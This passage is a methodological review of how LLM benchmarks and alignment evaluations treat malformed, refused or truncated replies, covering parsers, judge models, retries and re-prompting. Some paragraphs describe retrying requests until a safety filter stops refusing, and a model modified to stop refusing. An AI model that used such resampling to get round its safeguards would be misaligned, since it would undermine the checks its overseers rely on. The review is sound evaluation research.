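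The large shifts in rank do not seem to depend on which questions the benchmarks happen to contain. When Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions 5,000 times, every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. They did not estimate how much the rankings would vary if the same models answered the same questions again.

### When a patch recovers an answer

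A patch recovers an answer if the model committed to one and only the packaging was wrong.

In the recruitment benchmark *EHR-Bench*, models read a résumé and a job description and return a verdict on the candidate, with an explanation, as JSON. The parser could decode only 298 of MiniMax-M3's 872 replies, but a pattern search found a verdict in all of them. For the other eleven models, the parser decoded at least 97.8% of replies.

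The accuracy of MiniMax-M3's verdicts depends on what happens to the other 574 replies:

| Treatment | Correct verdicts | Denominator | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count undecodable replies as wrong (the benchmark's rule) | 237 | 872 | 27.2% |
| Drop them | 237 | 298 | 79.5% |
| Patch them with the pattern search | 611 | 872 | 70.1% |

The patched figure is the most believable because it uses a verdict that the model wrote in every case. Compared with that figure, the benchmark's rule understated accuracy by 43 points, and dropping the undecodable replies would have overstated it by about nine. If the pattern search and the parser agree on the decodable replies, the verdict was correct in 79.5% of those and in 65.2% of the undecodable ones. The readable replies here were not a fair sample of the whole, possibly because harder cases also led the model to write messier replies.

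The patch would raise MiniMax-M3's verdict accuracy by 43 points, moving it from last to ninth of twelve on verdicts. Its overall benchmark score would rise by only about 1.8 points, because verdicts make up half of the score on this task and the task has a weight of one-twelfth. MiniMax-M3 would then have 70.8, still just behind the next model's 70.9. A large error in one part of a benchmark can therefore have little effect on the overall score.

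Multiple-choice answers can need the same sort of patch. Primus-Merged, one of the security models in the cybersecurity audit, often gave the correct letter on RedSage-Bench and then carried on in prose. Its responses scored 0.3% under a rule that accepted only the letter, and the same responses scored 80.0% under a rule that checked only how they began. RedSage-Bench computes both scores and does not name either as the official one. The looser rule also raised the scores of three other models by 24.5 to 75.2 points. For the remaining six, the two scores differed by less than two points.

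A patch can also fix the visible fault but leave another. In Verma's study, 52.0% of the fenced outputs still had another fault after the Markdown fence was removed. The share was 54.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which produced most of the fenced outputs, but only 9.8% for Claude Sonnet 5. Across all models, removing fences would lower the share of invalid attempts from 28.2% to 20.0%.

Most of the hidden errors were overlong text, and some of the length limits were barely too low. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote no fences, exceeded a 250-character limit eight times, with texts of 251 to 315 characters. When Verma checked the same 178 stored outputs from that model against higher limits, failures fell from 28 to 10. Raising a limit leaves the answer as the model wrote it, while cutting the text to fit could remove a qualification at the end. Verma tested only whether outputs matched the format,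 so the study does not show how many of the recovered outputs had the right content.

Hidden errors can also make an experiment appear to have an effect it didn't have. In Verma's tests, a fenced output fails before its length is checked, so any length error in it goes unrecorded. When Verma tried a prompt with worked examples on Claude Haiku 4.5, fenced outputs fell from 49.0% of attempts to 25.0%, while recorded length errors rose from 14.4% to 22.7%, as if the examples had made the model more verbose. Including the length errors in fenced outputs, the rate was 37.8% with the original prompt and 36.9% with the examples. The two groups of attempts differed in size and in the questions they covered, so Verma draws no conclusion about which prompt was better.

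### When a patch invents an answer

A patch invents an answer when it returns something the model never output. This happened in the cybersecurity audit when GPT-5.4 was tested on SecEval, one of the eight benchmarks. SecEval limits each answer to five tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The evaluation program saved the error messages as responses and searched them for the letters A to D. A few of the letters it found happened to match the right answers, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

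A score less suspicious than 0.3% can have the same fault. On one SECURE task, Primus-Merged repeated the list of options or wrote an explanation instead of choosing an answer in 950 of 1,072 questions. SECURE's creators had not released a program for reading answers, so Berriche and colleagues reconstructed one. It took the first option letter it found, which in a repeated list is A. The program counted these responses as readable, so a high validity rate would not have revealed the problem.

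GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 0.1% on RedSage-Bench under both rules that looked for a letter at the start of the response. A lenient pattern search through the same responses gave it 25.5%, about what random guessing among four options would produce, so the search was probably finding letters in text that was not an answer. In the standardised run, GPT-OSS scored between 80% and 91% on each of the benchmark's five tasks.

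Repairing broken JSON carries a similar risk. Suppose a model has to list the relevant results in a set of documents, and its reply reaches the length limit just after the opening bracket of the list. A library that closes open brackets turns this fragment into a valid, empty list, and the program records zero relevant results, even though the model had not yet reached its first item. A parser error would have alerted the evaluator, but the empty list passes the format check and looks as if the model found nothing relevant.

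### Second models as readers

A second model can understand phrasing that a pattern search would miss, but it can also report an answer when the response contains none. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested how much it matters which parser or model reads the responses. They gave 68 models pairs of code samples, each pair containing a function with a security flaw and the same function after a fix. A model got credit for a pair only if it flagged the flawed version and cleared the fixed one. Each response had to start with either "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable". A simple parser read that line, and three judge models separately read the full responses.

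Replacing the parser with a judge made almost no difference for most models. It changed the median model's score by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, though changes for individual models ranged from −0.11 to +0.17. Where a response had a verdict line, the judges agreed with it in 96.8% to 99.9% of cases for the median model, depending on the judge.

About 5,200 responses had no verdict line, but each judge returned a verdict for at least 99.7% of them. Depending on the judge, 44% to 57% of these verdicts were "vulnerable" and the rest were "not vulnerable". This near-even split does not prove that the judges were guessing, because half of the functions were vulnerable. Some of the responses also contained a usable verdict in another format. For example, VulnLLM-R-7B wrote "Correct Answer: vulnerable", the format from its training, for 27% of functions. Counting these answers as verdicts raised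 the model's score from 0.07 to 0.12.

Other verdicts had no such basis. Grok 4.3, which Cichoń and Dmitruk used as an additional judge, returned "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty outputs. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 left out the verdict line in 19% of its responses. It scored 0.10 with the parser and between 0.16 and 0.20 with the judges, so part of its score depended on which judge was used. The judges were more consistent on the seven models that the researchers accessed through commercial interfaces, agreeing on 21 or 22 of the 22 responses without a verdict line. The sample is very small, but it suggests that the problem is worst with models whose output is messy.

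Judges can also overrule a verdict that the model did give. A version of gpt-oss-20b, modified to stop it refusing requests, wrote "vulnerable" for both functions in 99% of pairs and scored 0.006 when a parser read its verdicts. The judges agreed with only 63% to 66% of its verdict lines and raised its score to between 0.16 and 0.18. The model's explanations may well have contradicted its verdicts, in which case the parser and the judges were measuring different things. A paper that gave either score without saying whether a parser or a judge read the answers would leave out most of what determined it.

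Part of the difficulty in this study comes from the question the judges were given. They had to answer true or false to whether the analysis concluded that the function was vulnerable, with no option for an analysis that reached no conclusion. The judge in the cybersecurity audit could return "NONE" and was instructed not to infer or improve an answer. It returned "NONE" for a response in which Llama-3.3 named the correct weakness early on, contradicted itself repeatedly and never settled on an answer. A search for the correct identifier would have found it in that response. An alignment evaluation needs such a label even more, because without it a judge has to record a refusal to choose between A and B as one or the other.

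A judge can still make mistakes when it has a label for missing answers. The audit's judge used that label in 1,733 of 486,620 gradings, and a second judge model agreed in 94.6% of those cases that the response contained no committed answer. Two people then checked 120 gradings from the hardest groups and found 113 correct. The judge's mistakes included crediting an answer that the model had not committed to and overlooking a committed answer.

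## Are format failures linked to what the model was saying?

Format failures are often linked to what the model was saying, although the evidence is stronger for some kinds of question than for others. On political opinion questions, most of the malformed replies researchers have read avoided taking a side, which the answer format did not allow. On maths and diagnosis tasks, many malformed replies stopped before reaching an answer. A few models almost never break the format, so the link hardly matters for them.

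Most of the studies below measured only how often replies were malformed. These rates can show that failures cluster on certain questions or conditions, but not what the lost replies would have added to the score.

### Opinions and refusals

The clearest evidence comes from older models. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on a political map. The test has four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral one. The prompt listed these answers but did not tell the model to pick one. A string-matching program then sorted the 620 replies, accepting a reply as valid if, for example, it named exactly one of the answers.

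Both versions of GPT-4, one version of GPT-3.5 and a smaller model called Zephyr gave no valid replies. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave an invalid reply to about a quarter of the propositions. All the models ran at a setting meant to make replies deterministic, so plain retries should not have helped.

Two of the researchers read 100 invalid replies, ten from each model. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. The researchers also labelled what else each reply did. By their labels, 63 argued both sides of the proposition, 22 argued one side, 6 refused to answer and 9 did none of these. They at first disagreed on 18 of these labels, and ten of the disagreements were about whether a reply was a refusal, so the count of refusals is uncertain. Even so, flat refusals were a small minority, and an evaluator who counted only explicit refusals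 would have missed most of the replies that avoided a choice.

Every valid reply took a side, because the test defines validity that way, but only 22% of the sampled invalid replies did. A second model asked to label each invalid reply "agree" or "disagree" would therefore have had to assign most of the rest a position they did not take. Two of the twelve earlier studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed used a classifier with only those two labels.

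Format and content are linked in this study partly by definition, because the program counted any reply that began with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" as invalid. It would have treated a well-argued neutral answer the same way. Forced-choice alignment tests share this property, so the result is relevant to them. But it doesn't show how often a model chooses an option and then formats it incorrectly. Unlike most evaluations, the study also used a prompt that didn't require a choice.

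When Röttger and colleagues added such a demand, both GPT-3.5 versions gave valid replies at least 80.6% of the time, while the GPT-4 versions still gave few or none. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction but stopped when the prompt added that the user would lose their job otherwise. The rate of valid replies under a forceful prompt is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would have avoided the question without one.

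### Which questions go unanswered

Newer models answer most survey questions, and their refusals are concentrated on a few. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) asked ten commercial models 53 European Social Survey questions about values and opinions, 20 times each. The prompt asked for a whole number on a stated scale, and a rule-based program extracted it. In a hand check of 127 replies that contained more than a single number, the program was right 97.6% of the time.

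The refusal rate, which seems to include other unusable replies, ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. At least one model gave no answer to each of eight questions, so the researchers left those questions out of the main analysis for all ten models. Most of the eight were about controversial topics or specific institutions. Four were also among the questions that human respondents skipped most often.

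The study gives refusal rates with and without the eight questions, which lets readers estimate how many refusals were responses to those questions. If refusals were spread evenly across questions, these eight would account for 15% of them.

| Model | Refusal rate, all 53 questions | Refusal rate, other 45 questions | Share of refusals on the eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 93% |
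| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 4.1% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 7.4% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 11.8% | 52% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning effort | 11.2% | 11.4% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 and Mistral Medium 3.5 have nearly the same overall validity rate, but they seem to fail for different reasons. GPT-5.2 declined particular questions, while Mistral's failures were spread almost perfectly evenly across questions, which looks more like a formatting fault than a reaction to the subject. Reporting only one validity rate per model would hide this difference.

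Some of this concentration is expected, because the researchers chose the eight questions for having gone unanswered. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, seems never to have answered seven of the 53 questions. The selection explains GPT-5.5's results less well, since that model left only one question completely unanswered but still had nearly all its refusals among the eight.

Leaving out the eight questions made little difference to the study's main result, a score between 0 and 1 for how closely a model's answers match those of survey respondents. No model's score moved by more than 0.03, and the top six models kept their order. DeepSeek V4, which answered every question, scored 0.632 on the full set and 0.608 without the eight. If all questions count equally, it scored about 0.77 on the eight alone, so they were not typical. The loss was selective, but eight questions out of 53 were too few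 to change the average much. A study specifically about controversial topics would have lost much of its material.

### When the experimental condition changes who answers

Refusals do more damage to an experiment if one condition provokes more of them than another. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four published experiments on motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason towards a conclusion one already favours. They requested 3,574 replies from each of ten models. Each reply had to give a question number followed by a numeric rating, such as a rating of support for a policy.

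If more than 10% of a model's replies were missing in any condition, the researchers removed that model from the relevant analysis. Only three of the ten models produced enough replies in all four experiments. In 18 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, at least one condition was missing 10% or more of its replies. The missing replies were significantly uneven across conditions in 17 of those 18, and in 13 the researchers could link them to a particular manipulation.

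Models reacted differently to the same manipulation. In an experiment that asked for views on an energy law, some prompts warned that the respondent would have to justify their party affiliation. Claude 3 Haiku failed to respond only in those conditions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had many missing replies when the prompt did not ask for a justification. Dropping the missing replies would distort the same comparison between conditions differently for each model.

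Another experiment asked about oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a US immigration bill. Six models had significantly more missing answers in the control conditions, where the prompt gave neither arguments nor party positions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic retired during the study, answered 6 of 47 control prompts about drilling and none of the 47 about the DREAM Act. Pate and colleagues report that models that resisted answering described themselves as AI systems without opinions on such issues. The experiment measures every other condition against the control, so losing most of the control replies undermines every comparison. In Temkit's study of yes-or-no judgements, parser failures differed by only a few percentage points between conditions.

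The fourth experiment is closer to a null result. Three models left many unevenly distributed gaps, but no single manipulation explained them for any model.

Pate and colleagues describe missing replies as models "opting out", which may be too strong. Eleven of the 18 combinations with many missing replies involved reasoning models, which generate long intermediate text before they answer. The researchers limited most of these models to 2,000 tokens, after finding in trial runs that they often failed to respond within 1,000. Some of the apparent opt-outs may therefore be replies that hit the token limit before the model answered, and a count of missing ratings cannot distinguish the two.

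A follow-up test helps with this because it covered only the five models that don't reason at length before answering. The researchers replaced the strict format with a request to give reasons before the final answer, and far fewer replies were missing. The new prompt may not explain the whole drop, because a researcher also read every reply in which the program found no number and recovered answers by hand.

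The replies that were still missing came mostly from conditions where the prompt supplied no information. GPT-4o mini still had 18 of 47 control replies missing on the DREAM Act, and Claude 3 Haiku had 7 of 47 missing on drilling and 8 of 49 on carbon nanotubes. A rigid format or a careless parser doesn't explain these gaps, so they are the study's best evidence that the topic itself caused the non-response.

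### Refusals in hiring decisions

The evidence from hiring questions is much weaker. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* gave eleven models short descriptions of fictional people and asked for ratings, such as how likely the model would be to hire a job applicant. The hiring task produced 76,800 replies per model. A program accepted a reply if it contained one clear rating, and the researchers inspected some of the rest.

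The six instruction-tuned models gave invalid replies to between 0.0% and 1.9% of the hiring prompts. These included a few refusals, but the study does not report how many. The base models' rates ranged from 19.9% to 77.4%, mainly because they continued the text without answering or listed several ratings, so their invalid replies are usually not refusals.

Subject matter may have affected the rate of invalid replies in one case. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B gave invalid replies 1.9% of the time when asked about hiring and 13.7% of the time when asked how socially close it could imagine being to a person described by religion, origin and employment. The second question is more personal, and a model might well refuse it more often. But that task was also in German and had seven answer options instead of five. Without a count of refusals, any of these differences could explain the gap.

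### Hard questions and unfinished answers

Questions with a known right answer allow a more direct comparison, because a judge can mark even an unreadable reply as correct or incorrect. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) tested 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks, with replies limited to 2,048 tokens. The prompt told models to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer, and a pattern search looked for that line. A judge model separately decided whether each reply was correct, and it agreed with human labels in 97.5% of 3,212 checks.

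The same model's failure rate could vary widely between kinds of task. On maths problems with free-form answers, the search could not read over 60% of replies from Llama-3 70B and around 20% from Qwen-3 32B. On multiple-choice questions, medium and large models often had almost no unreadable replies. Difficulty may be part of the reason, but the maths tasks also allow many more ways of writing an answer, and the comparison does not separate these two factors.

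The unreadable maths replies from these two models differed greatly in how often they were correct. More than 60% of Llama-3 70B's maths replies were unreadable, and 29.0% of all its maths replies were unreadable but correct, so up to about 48% of the unreadable ones were correct. For Qwen-3 32B, 2.6% of all maths replies were unreadable but correct, which is about 13% of its unreadable ones.

Counting unreadable replies as wrong therefore did Qwen little harm, while the pattern search moved Llama down an average of 13 places among the 36 models on maths. The number of unreadable replies alone would not reveal this difference. On the multiple-choice tasks, unreadable replies lowered scores by at most about one percentage point for the models the paper lists with 4 billion parameters or more. This null result is useful because many alignment tests use multiple choice.

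When some replies run out of tokens, the questions with finished replies can also be unusually easy. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, tested models on 200 cases from traditional Chinese medicine. Each case had two tasks, in which models chose the matching syndromes and the underlying disease processes from ten options. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by their overlap with experts' choices, and missing answers got 0. Models could generate up to 8,192 tokens. For reasoning models in this study, unreadable replies were in effect unfinished ones.

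The last column below divides the score by the share of readable replies, which gives roughly what the drop rule would have reported.

| Model and task | Unreadable replies | Score, unreadable counted as 0 | Approximate score, unreadable dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, syndromes | 61.5% | 0.289 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, disease processes | 67.0% | 0.212 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, syndromes | 37.5% | 0.443 | 0.71 |
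| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, disease processes | 49.0% | 0.298 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-32B, syndromes | 0% | 0.551 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B, disease processes | 0% | 0.523 | 0.52 |

Dropping the unfinished replies would move DeepSeek-V4-Flash from well below Qwen3-32B to well above it. That could mean Flash is better when it finishes, or that it finished mainly on the easier cases.

A second set of runs favours the explanation that the cases Flash finished were easier. Liu and colleagues gave Flash a structured procedure and a limit of 32,768 tokens. It then answered at least 87% of cases and scored 0.556 on syndromes and 0.482 on disease processes. The procedure lowered scores by almost 0.09 on cases that Flash had always finished without it. Adding that amount back gives about 0.64 and 0.57, still below the 0.75 and 0.64 in the table, as we would expect if the unfinished cases were harder than average. This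 correction is rough, because the procedure may have affected scores differently on the other cases.

### Truncation without a change of question

Repeating the same questions with a shorter token limit shows how much truncation alone can affect results. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested models on 14 basic tasks such as adding, sorting and finding an average, with 42,000 problems for each open-weight model. They then repeated the test for nine reasoning models with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

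For Qwen3-4B, the share of replies that followed the format instruction fell from 91.57% to 41.30%, and accuracy fell from 81.90% to 31.73%. The problems were elementary in both runs, so a validity rate of around 40% does not necessarily mean that a test is hard or its subject sensitive. Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy also fell, from 72.23% to 53.48%, although 90.21% of its replies still followed the instruction.

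These figures also imply that Qwen3-4B's correctly formatted replies were somewhat less accurate with the tight limit than without it, the opposite of what the DeepSeek results suggest. With the limit, at most 77% of them can have been right, even if every right answer was in the correct format. Without it, at least 80% must have been right, even if every badly formatted reply was also correct. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that truncation always inflates the score of the remaining replies.

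The same study offers a likely reason why Qwen-3 32B's unreadable maths replies were so rarely correct. The model used an average of 2,846 tokens per problem on basic arithmetic with no tight limit. If it reasoned the same way in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' tests, a 2,048-token limit would have cut off many replies before the final line.

A long reply can also contain a correct answer that no parser accepts. When asked for 567 − 234 under the short limit, Qwen3-0.6B gave 333 and then filled the remaining space with hundreds of random characters. Srivastava and colleagues classified about 5,000 replies by hand and found that such failures to stop made up under 2% of long replies overall.

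Self-contradiction was more common, and was the main pattern in 22% of long replies from Qwen3 models and 34% of those from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The study does not report how many of these replies were malformed. But a model that keeps reversing itself may have given several candidate answers by the time it reaches the limit, and a patch that takes the last one would record an answer the model might have later rejected.

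Excluding contradictory replies is reasonable when measuring what a model can do when it reaches a conclusion, but harder to defend when measuring how it behaves, because failing to settle on an answer is also behaviour. A reply that alternates between lying and telling the truth is not neutral, and dropping such replies removes the cases in which the model was most divided.

### Models that almost never break the format

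Some models produce so few malformed replies that the content of those replies can hardly affect a score. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* reports an invalid rate of 0.0%, to one decimal place, for the three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models on all four rating tasks, the largest of which had 518,400 replies per model. At that rate, retrying or dropping the malformed replies could change a reported percentage by at most about 0.05 points, even if every one of them differed from the rest.

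However, a model that follows the format in one test may not do so in another. Liu and colleagues could read at least 99.5% of Qwen3-4B's replies in the medical test, where the limit was 8,192 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the same model followed the format on fewer than half of the arithmetic problems. The validity rate depends on the prompt, parser and length limit as well as the model, and changing any of them can make a harmless repair harmful.

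### From survey answers to misbehaviour

None of these studies measured deception, sabotage or harmful compliance, and none compared misbehaviour in malformed and valid replies to the same prompts. The opinion studies are the closest guide, because alignment evaluations also ask models to choose between options they might decline. The maths results are a poorer guide to how malformed replies differ in content from valid ones, because a wrong sum is little like a refusal to cause harm. They are still relevant to alignment tests of reasoning models, which can also run out of tokens while working through a moral dilemma.

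The direction of the bias in a test of harmful choices depends on whether the malformed replies are mostly refusals or mostly arguments for the harmful option. In Röttger and colleagues' sample, 22 replies argued for one side, so malformed replies may not all be refusals.

The problem also arises with agents, whose programs expect a tool call. An agent that objects to a task may write an explanation instead, and an agent that is willing to do the task but leaves out a bracket can trigger the same parser error. If the program asks both to try again and saves only the calls that work, a reader of the log can't tell which one objected.

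## When does retrying or re-prompting bias the result?

Resending a request after an infrastructure failure is usually harmless, but resampling a malformed reply can bias the result. Some faults fall between these cases because they come from outside the model but affect some responses more often than others.

### Interrupted responses

Training a model involves generating huge numbers of responses on shared hardware. DeepSeek can interrupt these jobs for more urgent work, and hardware failures can also stop them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report on its V4 models, calls it "mathematically incorrect" to regenerate unfinished responses from scratch. Doing so biases the results toward short responses, because long ones are more likely to be interrupted and each restart gives the model another chance to write a short one.

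DeepSeek's system therefore logs every token as soon as the model generates it. After a planned interruption, the system reloads the log and the model's saved internal state and continues from the next token. If a hardware fault has destroyed that state, the system rebuilds it by running the logged tokens through the model again. The report also mentions a slower remedy, regenerating with the same random seed on software that always gives the same output for the same input. Both remedies require control over the software that runs the model.

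DeepSeek was worried about training, but restarts cause the same selection effect in evaluations. Grabowski estimated how large the effect could be in *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper*. He gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the same prompt 100,000 times, asking it to choose at random whether to write a one-line poem, a haiku, a limerick or a novel chapter. Haikus made up 73.2% of the texts and averaged 15 words, while novel chapters made up 11.5% and averaged 503.

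The texts were real, but Grabowski simulated the interruptions. He assumed that they arrive at random, on average every *T* seconds. A request that takes *t* seconds then fails with probability

1 − exp(−*t*/*T*).

The exponential appears because a request has to get through every moment of its running time, and the probabilities of getting through each moment multiply. Grabowski set *T* to 31 seconds, which makes 10% of all requests fail. An average haiku takes 2.38 seconds and fails 7.4% of the time, while an average novel chapter takes 11.52 seconds and fails 31.0% of the time. He then retried every failed request until it succeeded.

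| | Without interruptions | With interruptions and retries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 73.51 | 59.40 | −19.2% |
| Texts of 600 words or more | 2,904 | 1,961 | −32.5% |
| Novel chapters | 11,499 | 8,919 | −22.4% |

Chapters' share of the surviving texts falls about as much as expected from the failure rates. About 69% of chapters survive an attempt, compared with 90% of all texts, so their share should fall by about 23% (0.69/0.90 ≈ 0.77).

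Few evaluators lose a tenth of their requests this way. If 1% failed, chapters would still fail about three times as often as the average text, but the number of chapters would fall by only about 2%. On a reliable connection, this bias is usually too small to matter. It could matter more in an alignment test where some replies take much longer than others. Suppose a model picks a letter after 2 seconds half the time and declines after 20 seconds of reasoning the other half. If interruptions come every 100 seconds on average, they cut off 2% of the quick replies and 18% of the slow ones, and retrying lowers the measured share of refusals from 50% to about 45.5%.

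Fixed limits bias which responses remain much more than random interruptions do, because a response that needs more than the limit fails however often the program retries. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested how models process many items in one prompt. Over-long output was the main reason for failure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7, while Qwen3.6-Plus had no invalid runs. When Qwen used up its reasoning allowance, the system made it give a final answer from a reserved allowance, and the study kept those answers. A comparison of valid answers therefore includes the cases in which Qwen reached its limit but excludes the equivalent cases for the other two models.

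### Deciding which failures to retry

*HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with the files on a personal computer, reruns malformed outputs, empty answers, certain tool failures and timeouts, but never wrong answers. An agent that reaches the time limit may simply have stopped making progress on the task, yet the rule gives it another chance that an agent with a wrong answer doesn't get. Grabowski similarly warns that a long request may be stuck in an endless loop of reasoning, so retrying it can raise the score.

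Some models can also get more attempts than others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) varied its rerun policy between models. Some models often reached their output limit or gave malformed answers, and the researchers typically reran those failures at least three times. They generally kept malformed outputs in the released files and flagged them, so readers could check how much the reruns mattered.

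Santos and colleagues followed a cleaner rule in their radio-burst study. They retried after technical failures, but never because a response was malformed. Their program saved malformed responses unchanged and flagged them. It did the same when a model's label contradicted its stated probability, instead of asking again for "a more convenient response".

Retrying timeouts could still have favoured short responses, but the study's settings prevented this. Its models always picked the most probable token, so a rerun should have produced the same response, as with DeepSeek's same-seed remedy. With random sampling, retrying timeouts could bias the result towards short responses.

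*TAF-MED* (2026) followed a similar rule in testing whether models keep refusing over several turns when a user says they intend to treat themselves. Resampling replies because of their content would do the most damage in a study of refusals like this one. The researchers retried a request only after a predefined technical failure, always with the same inputs and settings, and stored the retry count for each request. They kept replies that hit the length limit in the main analysis and then repeated the analysis without them.

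Resampling content is easier to defend when a malformed reply contains no usable answer. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can imitate random processes, for example by drawing 100 numbers from a given distribution. It allowed five consecutive retries before skipping a run. A reply without a number contains no draw, so it is reasonable to measure only the distribution of the numbers a model does give. Retrying could still bias the result, however, because most replies were limited to 64 tokens. If a model sometimes works through a calculation first, the limit would cut off those replies before they reached a number, and those numbers might have differed from the rest.

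### Retry settings in Inspect

The evaluation framework Inspect has an option, `retry_on_error`, that reruns a test item after an error and logs the original errors in `error_retries`. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that this can shift the results. If a bug in an agent appears only on certain kinds of input, those inputs are rerun more often and may have a higher chance of success. UK AISI advises users to check afterwards that retried items don't have significantly different results from the rest.

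This check is worth running but can miss the problem. Suppose an agent crashes on 100 tasks because it had gone off track, then solves 60 of them on the second attempt. If it also solves 60% of the other tasks, the check finds no difference, even though the agent failed all 100 on its first attempt. A difference might only mean that the agent crashed on harder tasks. To settle the question, an evaluator has to look at what the agent was doing when it crashed.

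Some providers run safety filters that can decline a request, and Inspect doesn't treat such a refusal as an error by default. An evaluator can change this with the `fail_on_refusal` option, but if `retry_on_error` is also on, Inspect reruns refused items along with crashed ones.

Inspect can also resend a refused request within a run. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* recommends this for requests "near the decision boundary of a filter", where a second attempt may succeed. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the standard agent doesn't retry refusals by default, but another built-in agent, `deepagent()`, retries up to three times. If a filter refuses a request half the time, independently on each attempt, three retries would lower the measured refusal rate from 50% to about 6%.

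Another option passes refused requests to a different model, so Claude Opus 4.8 may answer in place of Claude Fable 5. Inspect records each handoff, but a score calculated over all the answers combines the results of two models. These options are sensible for testing what a system can do, but wrong for measuring how often a model declines.

### How an error message changes the next answer

A re-prompt has a problem that a plain retry doesn't, because the model gives its second answer after being told that its first was unacceptable. Let *a*′ be the share of answers to the re-prompt that show misbehaviour. If every re-prompt produces a readable answer, the reported rate is *va* + (1 − *v*)*a*′, and the error is (1 − *v*)(*a*′ − *b*). On the dilemmas in the earlier example, where 40% of replies were malformed and the true rate was 20%, the evaluator would report 22% if *a*′ is 10% and 38% if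 it is 50%. The wording of the error message can therefore affect the reported rate by changing *a*′.

Error messages certainly change the format. In Verma's study, a Markdown fence caused all 475 of Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts to fail. After an error message, 240 of the second attempts passed, and 451 passed eventually. The other 24 all ended with text over a length limit. The message about the fence did not include that limit, so the model received it only later.

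Evidence on how retrying affects the content of answers comes mostly from tasks with a right answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how well models improve responses that contain planted errors. In one comparison, Gemini-3-Flash fixed 81.7% of the errors without user feedback and 90.9% with it, so most of the improvement came from the second attempt, and the feedback added about nine points. Because every response contained an error, these figures don't show how often a model abandons a well-supported answer.

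Very small models can instead become more likely to repeat a rejected answer. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on simulated tool calls and program repair. Each test compared the model's probability of writing a particular failing call before and after the conversation recorded that the call had failed. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failing one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from having the text of the failed call in the conversation. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

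*Failing to Explore* (2026), which tested models on search tasks, likewise found that models often persisted with an invalid query after seeing their error. Silent retries, which don't show the model its error, worked better. Gumaan found that retrying from a clean context led to the most repetition, but those models always chose the most probable token, so the same context produced the same result.

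Larger models are also sensitive to where the error message appears. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and varied how the conversation presented a failed tool call. When the fault was temporary, so that repeating the call was correct, and the error stayed in the tool's own message, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did. Some formats removed the failed exchange from the conversation, which caused severe failures to stop correctly in Llama models. Keeping the exchange and adding a new user message avoided those failures but did not work best for every model.

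Woo and colleagues also review an experiment that moved a false claim, unchanged, from the model's own reasoning to a message from another source. In maths and logic tasks, models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often after the move. A paper that reports only that it "re-prompted invalid outputs" omits details, such as where the earlier output was placed, that can have effects this large.

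None of these experiments measured how a refusal or a moral choice changes after a complaint about format, but the design in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) could be adapted to do so. Its experimental treatment was to discard an agent's first final answer and show the agent the original image and question again, with no mention of safety. An evaluator could add a format complaint to half of the repeats and compare the answers.

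The closest evidence so far comes from Röttger and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 usually took a side on political propositions when the prompt demanded it. Their demand was part of the first prompt, but a re-prompt that says "A or B only" applies much the same pressure, and only to the replies that avoided choosing. I therefore expect re-prompting in a forced-choice test to turn some refusals into choices, though the size of the effect is unknown.

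### When an error earns another turn

When an agent makes a malformed tool call, it usually gets an error message and another turn. In *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026), which trains models to act in simulated environments, Qwen3-VL-2B made at least one format error in 1,351 episodes and later returned to a valid format in all of them. A success rate for whole episodes doesn't show these errors.

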